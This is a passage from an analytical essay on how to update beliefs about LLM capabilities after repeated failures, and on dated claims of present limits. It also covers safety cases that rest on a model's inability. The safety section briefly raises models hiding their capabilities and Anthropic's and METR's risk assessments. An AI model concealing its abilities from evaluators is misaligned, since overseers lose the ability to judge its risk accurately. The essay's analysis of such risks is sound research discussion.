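|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

How much a failure so far should lower the odds therefore depends mostly on when one expected success. Anyone who shared Chollet's expectation that models would need about a year to master ARC-AGI-3 had little reason to lose confidence when GPT-5.6 did badly on it after four months.

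A wrong estimate of when a technique will succeed can badly distort the estimate of whether it ever will. Suppose that in 1995 someone gave machines an even chance of ever holding a natural conversation, and was 90% sure that if they ever could, they would by 2005. When machines still couldn't in 2005, that person should have lowered the chance that they ever would to 9%. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the person would have wrongly concluded that machines would probably never do this, because the expected date was wrong.

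### Seven empty drawers

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied how people revise their hopes when a search keeps failing. In their main puzzle, you are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in your desk, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open seven drawers and don't find it. How likely is the letter to be in the desk at all, and how likely is it to be in the last drawer?

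Two imaginary locked drawers can stand for the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else. The letter is then certain to be in one of ten drawers, with a 10% chance for each. After you have opened seven without finding the letter, the eighth desk drawer and the two locked ones are left, and they are still equally likely. The eighth drawer is the only place left in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk is one third.

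After $i$ empty drawers, the chance $L_i$ that the letter is in the desk and the chance $S_i$ that it is in the next drawer are

$$L_i = \frac{8-i}{10-i}, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{10-i}.$$

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer lowers the long-run hope because it rules out a place in the desk while the two locked drawers remain. It also raises the short-run hope because the letter has fewer places left to be. So a supporter of LLMs can be right that the next model has a better chance than any before it, and a sceptic can also be right that the whole effort looks less promising than it once did.

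People find this hard. Of 61 students who answered two problems of this kind, none worked out the correct numbers, and only 12 saw that long-run hope falls while short-run hope rises. In about two thirds of the answers, students held one number fixed. Some insisted that the letter still had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty, which is the mistake made by enthusiasts who ignore every failure. Others took off ten percentage points for every empty drawer, which leaves only 10% after seven. Critics who subtract the same amount for each failure are making that mistake.

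AI research is a less orderly search. Falk and colleagues also imagine a professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. With each failure, both the chance that the letter is in her desk and the chance of finding it on the next try fall. After seven failures, they are 61% and under 8%. The chance of success on the next try rises only if failures rule something out. Developers rule something out when they learn why a training recipe failed, but when they keep trying slight variations on it, they are more like the professor, who may be reopening a drawer she has already searched.

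You can also overlook the letter. If you have a 50% chance of noticing it when you open the right drawer, finding nothing in seven drawers lowers the chance that it is in the desk to 69%, not 33%. Poor elicitation has the same effect, so GPT-5.6's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were weaker evidence than they looked.

It can make sense to keep searching even as success looks less likely. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) modelled a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one of them can succeed. They proved that if the search is worth starting, the best plan is to continue until the innovation is found, and that there is some chance it never will be. So in their model, the fact that a rational researcher is still searching is not evidence that there is anything to find.

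### When each attempt is better than the last

Laplace's rule of succession seems to avoid the need to guess when success should come. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Applying Bayes' rule to $n$ failures in a row then gives

$$P(\text{success on the next attempt}) = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

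*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to AGI. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have put the AI founders' chance of success at 50% in their first year and 91% within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99% without any change in the research.

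Davidson's own model starts from a much lower chance for the first year, $1/N$, which becomes $1/(N+n)$ after $n$ failures. With $N = 300$, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because the model never expected quick success. The size of the drop also depends on how firmly one holds the first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which 100 failures lower a loosely held estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but a firmly held one only to 1 in 110.

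Both versions assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is plainly wrong for successive generations of LLMs. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and each new model has twice the time horizon of the last. Under a simple version of METR's curve, a model with a horizon of $h$ hours succeeds with probability $h/(h+8)$. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this curve applies to the task and a 50% chance that no LLM will ever do it. Each model tries once, and all of them fail.

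| Next model's horizon | Failures so far | Some LLM will do it | The next model will do it | Laplace's rule for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 48% | 5% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 39% | 13% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 30% | 15% | 14% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| 32 hours | 7 | 7% | 5% | 11% |

In this example, the estimated chance that the next model succeeds should rise tenfold over the first five failures, because those models were too weak for their failures to mean much. Laplace's rule instead lowers it from the start. The estimate should fall only once models fail at a task that the trend suggests they should manage. A 2011 forum post, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, asked whether the continued absence of advanced AI should at some point make people lower their estimates. Here, that point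 comes when the models' horizon passes the length of the task.

Davidson knew that a constant yearly chance of success was unrealistic and tried several alternatives. Counting growth in research effort instead of years raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. That makes the simpler model reasonable for someone who has no idea how many steps remain, but people who follow AI research usually have some idea, because they can see how close the latest systems came.

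### Near misses

Davidson's model takes account of whether AGI exists yet but not of how close researchers are, and Davidson lists this as a weakness. Bayes' rule can use such information if one asks how likely each kind of failure would be for a capable technique and for an incapable one. These invented numbers describe a technique at one point in its development:

| Result so far | If the technique is capable | If it is incapable | Probability that it is capable, starting from 50% |
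|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Near miss | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Complete failure | 30% | 90% | 25% |

Someone who heard only that the technique had not succeeded would lower the probability from 50% to 44%. Learning that it had failed but come close should raise the probability to 83%.

A near miss is good evidence for a technique only if incapable techniques rarely come so close, which is not true of Carlini's towers to the moon. Partial scores can also come from shortcuts, as some did on ConceptARC. A near miss is better evidence when the part that succeeded needed the same ability as the part that failed.

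In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's Astra failed on the Millennium Prize problems but produced results on ten other major problems. The failure alone would have made people more doubtful that an LLM could help to prove something as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, as one did in November. Astra's results on the other problems were stronger evidence that an LLM could, because a system with no prospect of such a proof would have been unlikely to produce them.

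### Nine years since the transformer

Suppose the sceptics are right that LLMs will never reach AGI. How long would it take to invent something that could? In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates this from age alone, using Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If $a$ years have passed since the last comparable invention, the chance of waiting more than another $w$ years is

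$$P(W > w) = \frac{a}{a+w}.$$

The median wait has a 50% chance of being exceeded, so setting the formula equal to $1/2$ gives $w = a$. For the 25th percentile, the chance of a longer wait is $3/4$, which gives $w = a/3$. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years earlier, so the median wait for an equally important invention is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For an invention as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years and the 25th percentile is about five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another breakthrough of that size should assign a 25% chance to getting it within three to five years.

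The formula is closely related to Laplace's rule, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains. After $n$ failures, Laplace's rule makes the chance of another $n$ failures

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n+2}{n+3} \times \cdots \times \frac{2n}{2n+1} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is close to one half when $n$ is large. The law can therefore hold even if the yearly chance of a breakthrough never changes, because a long wait suggests that this unknown chance is small.

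Alexander considers that the easy ideas may be gone, but thinks the growing number of researchers more than makes up for this and treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Ord's mathematics gives a median further wait of under four years after nine years without a breakthrough, if the yearly chance of one rises in proportion to the time since the last. The wait could be much longer than nine years if ideas are getting harder to find faster than the field is growing.

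The physicist Carlton Caves criticized this way of reasoning long before anyone applied it to LLMs. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit fell at a random point in its existence. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down twenty years later. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) replied with the example of a woman turning 50. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because we know roughly how long people live. Caves showed that it is justified only for someone who knows of no relevant time scale.

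People do know something about the time scale of AI research, including how many researchers there are and how long earlier breakthroughs took. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning. In 2009, Lindy's law would have given a median wait of another 42 years and only a 2% chance of a breakthrough within a year. Modern deep learning arrived the next year, by Alexander's dating. One unlikely result doesn't refute a law about probabilities, but it shows that a paradigm's age may be a poor guide to when its successor will arrive.

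The estimate also depends on which past advance the wait is counted from. Alexander's list includes chain of thought, in 2024. If AGI needed only another advance of that size, the median wait would be two years. But the next invention as important as the transformer may not supply what AGI lacks. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, Alexander's 25% would fall to about 12%.

Lindy's law can support either side, because it predicts that whatever one chooses to measure will persist. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Alexander applied it to the rapid improvement of AI since 2019 and got a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend would last less than two. A sceptic could use the same law to predict seven more years of LLMs making things up, since they have done so for just as long. Alexander recommends the law as a default for people without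 a model of how the process works, and says that understanding the process is better. That is sensible, but it makes the law a poor reply to anyone with a specific reason to expect a different duration.

### Why reasonable people get different answers

Nobody can measure the prior or the expected date of success directly. A prior may come from arguments about a technique's design or from a reference class of earlier cases, and it should leave some room for unforeseen ways round an obstacle. Expected dates come from trends such as METR's, from the resources going into the work, or from judgement. Davidson acknowledged that the inputs were subjective, and different plausible choices gave chances of AGI by 2036 ranging from 1% to 18%.

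Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 50% chance that LLMs will ever do a certain job. Ana thinks that if they can, success is equally likely in each of the next five years. Ben spreads the same 50% over fifty years. After four years without success, they disagree:

| | LLMs will ever do the job | LLMs will do it next year |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17% | 17% |
| Ben | 48% | 1% |

Ana now sounds the more sceptical of the two when people ask whether the technique will ever succeed, but the more optimistic when they ask about next year. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They started with the same prior and saw the same failures, but Ana expected success sooner, so the failures lowered her odds of eventual success more.

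Expert forecasts differ in a similar way. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord compares his forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. Ord argues that when informed people disagree this much, others should also spread their estimates over a wide range of dates.

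Broad forecasts like these are hard to refute. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the AI he described would not exist by the end of 2030, and Ord gave about an 80% chance that his would not exist by early 2031. Suppose someone starts out trusting the two forecasts equally, and neither kind of AI has arrived by then. If we ignore the difference between the two definitions, that person's confidence in Ord's forecast should rise only from 50% to 62% under Bayes' rule. Forecasts about narrower tasks, with results due every few months, would show much sooner whose expectations were better.

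## How to state a present limit while progress continues

Most published tests of LLMs describe models that already have a successor. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared LLMs with one another or with another standard. The newest model in a publication was typically 474 days old when the publication appeared online. Gabashvili could identify a successor to that model for 711 of the 2026 publications, and 97% of those came out after the successor's release, up from 69% in 2023.

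Slow journals are only part of the cause. Where the dates were available, the newest model in an article was typically 299 days old when the journal received it, and publication took another 137 days. Four in five of the articles that appeared after a successor's release were already out of date when the researchers submitted them. Preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, had a shorter median delay of 218 days. More than three quarters of the publications concerned health, so the delay may differ in other fields.

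Scientists also seem to move on from each model faster than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how often scientists used 62 LLMs as research tools. With each later year of release, a model's use peaked 27% sooner and stayed above half the peak for 23% less time. These estimates leave out models whose use was still rising, which may make recent models look shorter-lived than they are.

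### Old models and outdated claims

A finding about a model stays true as the model ages. If GPT-4 failed a test in 2023, it still failed that test. Gabashvili points out that a successor may do no better on the same task, and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to study an older model. Explanations can stay useful even longer than scores. Bai and colleagues' account of why standard fine-tuning doesn't teach multiplication would be just as useful if their two-layer network were ten years old.

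The problem is usually the wording. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". If the test was sound, the first sentence will always be true. The second is about whatever LLMs exist when someone reads it, and the experiment provides no evidence about most of them.

Iacono calls the age of the tested model "model age" and uses "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. Model age alone does not determine claim currency. A ranking of the best models may be wrong within weeks, while a finding about why students trust a chatbot may hold for years.

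In an audit of 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, Iacono found that 35 had tested at least one model that already had a newer version. Only seven identified the exact version they had tested, and three repeated some of the test on a successor. Iacono picked the 40 by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so the audit can't show how common these problems are.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give a better estimate, based on 18,574 papers. They had an LLM read the papers and checked a sample of its answers against those of human readers. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or LLMs in general rather than about the models tested. Of the papers with full text available, 18% gave the date of the test. Of those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on.

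Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found that both used models about equally far behind the best available. Outdated evidence is therefore a problem for optimists' claims as well as sceptics', although nobody has rerun the tests to see which conclusions would change.

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, found 14,648 papers on the limitations of LLMs from January 2022 to March 2025. Such papers made up more than 30% of all LLM research by the end of that period, and reasoning was the limitation they discussed most. The survey counts what researchers wrote about, so it can't show which limitations lasted. It also ends only months after reasoning training arrived, so many of the papers on reasoning can't have tested a model that had it. Citing one of them as evidence of a present limit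 requires checking whether newer models fail in the same way.

### Six parts of a dated claim

A claim about a present limit is much easier to check later if it states which system was tested, when, under what conditions, and how hard anyone tried to make it succeed. It also helps to give the claim's scope, the likely cause of the limit, a probability with a deadline, and the results that would count against the claim. Promises need the same details. The table rewrites one overconfident denial and one overconfident promise in this form, using the results from TASTE and the Remote Labor Index described earlier. The probabilities are illustrative, and other people could defend different ones.

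| | "LLMs will never be able to judge research" | "AI agents will soon do any freelance job" |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | In August 2026 the best LLM tested agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, against an estimated 77% for people. Three newer models did no better in November. | In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects. The best agent in October 2025 managed 2.5%. |
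| Conditions and effort | The testers used their own prompts, and few other people have tried to raise the score. | Anthropic reported the result for its own model and had every reason to get the best out of it. |
| Scope | LLMs available in 2026, choosing between written proposals in one field | Projects with a clear brief, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design |
| Likely cause | Reasoning training needs answers that someone can check quickly, and a proposal may take years to prove its worth. | Developers are improving both models and harnesses, and have strong commercial reasons to continue. |
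| Probability and deadline | 50% that no released LLM will reach 77% on at least 400 new pairs by the end of 2027 | 60% that some agent will reach 80% on new projects of the same kind by the end of 2027 |
| What would count against it | A better prompt gets one of the 2026 models to 77%, or a later model gets there with the same kind of training. | The best agent is still below 60% at the end of 2027, although developers have kept increasing their spending. |

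The test conditions matter because small disadvantages compound. Testers may use a cheaper model, switch off its reasoning, give it no tools and write only a simple prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine such choices each kept 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. In practice the effects overlap, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Readers can't estimate it without knowing the conditions.

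People can better judge when to reconsider a limit if the claim names its cause. If a developer finds a way to train models on slow, uncertain feedback, the claim about judging research becomes doubtful at once, before anyone repeats the test. The stated cause may also be wrong, so the last row includes a result that would count against it even if the original scores were accurate.

A single result can't refute a forecast of 50%, because the forecast treats both outcomes as equally likely. Such forecasts have to be scored in large numbers, for example with the Brier score, which is a reason to make many small, dated claims instead of one grand one. The number of new pairs also matters, because chance alone could put a score of 77% off by almost nine percentage points in either direction with 92 pairs, but only about four with 400.

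The rewritten denial leaves out "never" because the TASTE scores weren't evidence that LLMs will never be able to judge research. Some sceptics will feel that the denial has lost its point. If they have a general argument that LLMs can't judge research, they can still make it, and readers can then assess it separately from the scores.

Nobody will put six qualifications in a headline, but most of them can go in the text. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for research papers, but estimate that the three most important items would take about two sentences. Those items are the exact model, the level of AI that the conclusion is about, and whether reasoning was on. The headline can still include a date. "AI models tested in August were poor judges of research" is only two words longer than the denial it would replace.

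Someone also has to keep the claim up to date. Repeating a whole study after every new release would be expensive and often pointless, so Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as the hardest items or the most dangerous errors, and running only those on the new model. The researchers would publish the result as a dated addition and leave the original study unchanged. They would also name a date or an event, such as a major new release, that would prompt the next check. This is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether a small set reliably predicts what a full repeat would find.

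### When safety rests on inability

Developers sometimes rely on a present limit to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for AI safety cases. The simplest was inability, which means that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries to or someone asks it to.

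Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer identifies a step an amateur would need help with, then tests the model on a similar but easier task. The testers try as hard to make the model succeed as a determined attacker would. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the developer concludes that it couldn't help with the real step either.

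This argument is convincing for a weak model such as GPT-2. As models improve, the margin shrinks and each part of the argument needs more support. The testers may not have tried hard enough. Attackers may also have better software than the testers did, since a new harness can transform a model's performance after its release, as one did for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3. The model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, it lists that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

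An inability argument also needs a test that the model fails. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the August report, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Once models pass a test, developers can't use it to show what the models are unable to do, and need either a harder test or a different kind of argument.

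In May 2025, Anthropic could not establish that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was unable to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy set a threshold for models with that ability. The company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from anything they had tested before.

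Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold but "could not rule out the need" for stronger safeguards, so it applied them. These included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information, and better protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic also observed that settling a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, which is when the answer matters most.

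Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacked a capability. When it announced the decision, the company said that a model needs the stronger safeguards if it has reached the threshold or if the company hasn't yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. Anthropic could not establish that Opus 4 was far enough below that threshold, but it still relied on inability at the next level up, releasing the model only after judging that it did not need even stricter protections.

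### A safety judgement that wears out

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

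Agreement of this kind becomes weaker evidence each time the models improve. Good safeguards might still keep a somewhat more capable model safe, but if the risk was low because the models lacked ability, every gain in ability removes some of the reason for confidence. The review also had the same problem as the academic studies. It came out 97 days after the date its judgement applied to, and Anthropic released new top models the following month. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is modest evidence even about July.

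A judgement about a present limit can specify in advance which later systems it covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this also held for future models within a specified scope. Stating the scope tells readers which later models the assessment covers, but it is reliable only to the extent that the company can recognise a model that falls outside it.

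Another remedy is to act on expected abilities before anyone has observed them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which the company meets if it either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

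Safeguards take time to build and test, so a company that waits for proof of a dangerous ability will probably be late. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025, when it wanted to practise using the stronger protections before it definitely needed them. But acting before there is proof means relying on a forecast, which is as uncertain as extending a growth curve. Even with access to the company's private evidence, METR reported that much of what it saw had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together.

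### Who should bear the burden of proof

Carlini could not decide who has the burden of proof in arguments about the limits of LLMs. For decisions, the answer depends mostly on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, $L$ the expected harm if it does and nobody adds safeguards, $q$ the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and $c$ their cost. On average, the safeguards are worth having if

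$$p\,q\,L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{qL}.$$

Suppose safeguards cost \$10 million and would prevent half of the \$10 billion in harm expected if the model has a dangerous ability. They are worth adding if there is more than a 0.2% chance that it has the ability, so a developer who is 99% sure that it doesn't should still add them. In this case, it makes sense to demand very strong evidence from anyone who says the model lacks the ability.

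Now suppose a hospital is considering whether to let an LLM read scans without a doctor checking them. The more harmful mistake is to rely on an ability the model lacks, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says it can do the job. The hospital might reasonably refuse even at a 90% chance that it can, though the developer in the first example should act at 1%. Waiting can also do harm if the model is better than the doctors, and the hospital should take that into account. A researcher choosing a project for the next few months has much less to lose either way and doesn't need proof from anyone.

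These people could all agree about the evidence and still act differently. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes an action that would do serious harm if they were wrong, and it is heavier if the harm can't be undone. Anthropic could remove its extra safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but it could not have undone an attack that the model had made possible.

People make mistakes when they apply a standard from one setting to another. A safety team is right to plan for an ability that a model has a 1% chance of having, but the plan isn't evidence that the model has it, and an investor shouldn't treat it as a forecast. Likewise, a hospital's refusal to rely on an LLM doesn't show that the LLM is incapable.

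### Against treating every possibility as live

If "we can't rule it out" were always enough reason to take a precaution, it would justify any precaution against anything. Nobody can rule out that the next LLM will be able to design a new pandemic, or that it will cure most cancers. If we took both possibilities seriously merely because nobody had disproved them, a government could cite the pandemic to ban the model and the cancer cures to subsidise it.

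Careless use of the formula above makes this worse. When $L$ is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion probability seems to justify enormous spending, and anyone can make $L$ larger by telling a more frightening story. But no one can estimate such small probabilities accurately. The precaution may also have a tiny chance of causing its own disaster, for example by delaying a treatment or defence that people turn out to need, and there is usually no way to tell which tiny probability is larger.

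Precautions also have ordinary drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that its new safeguards would sometimes block legitimate questions and take extra computing power. It limited them to a narrow range of dangerous requests, which reduced both problems. A company that guarded equally against every imaginable danger would block far more useful work and have less time for the dangers that were actually getting closer, and people would stop listening to its warnings.

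A possibility deserves serious attention when there is a specific reason to expect it, such as a trend towards it, a near miss, or a plausible account of how it would happen. Anthropic had such reasons in 2025, because Opus 4 had done much better than its predecessor on relevant tests. The company had not applied Opus 4's safeguards to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it couldn't have proved that model harmless in every conceivable use.

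The same test applies to claims about what LLMs might achieve. Someone who says LLMs "might" soon run a company without human help should be able to point to agents that are getting better at some part of the job. If their only argument is that nobody has proved it impossible, there is no reason yet to plan for it.
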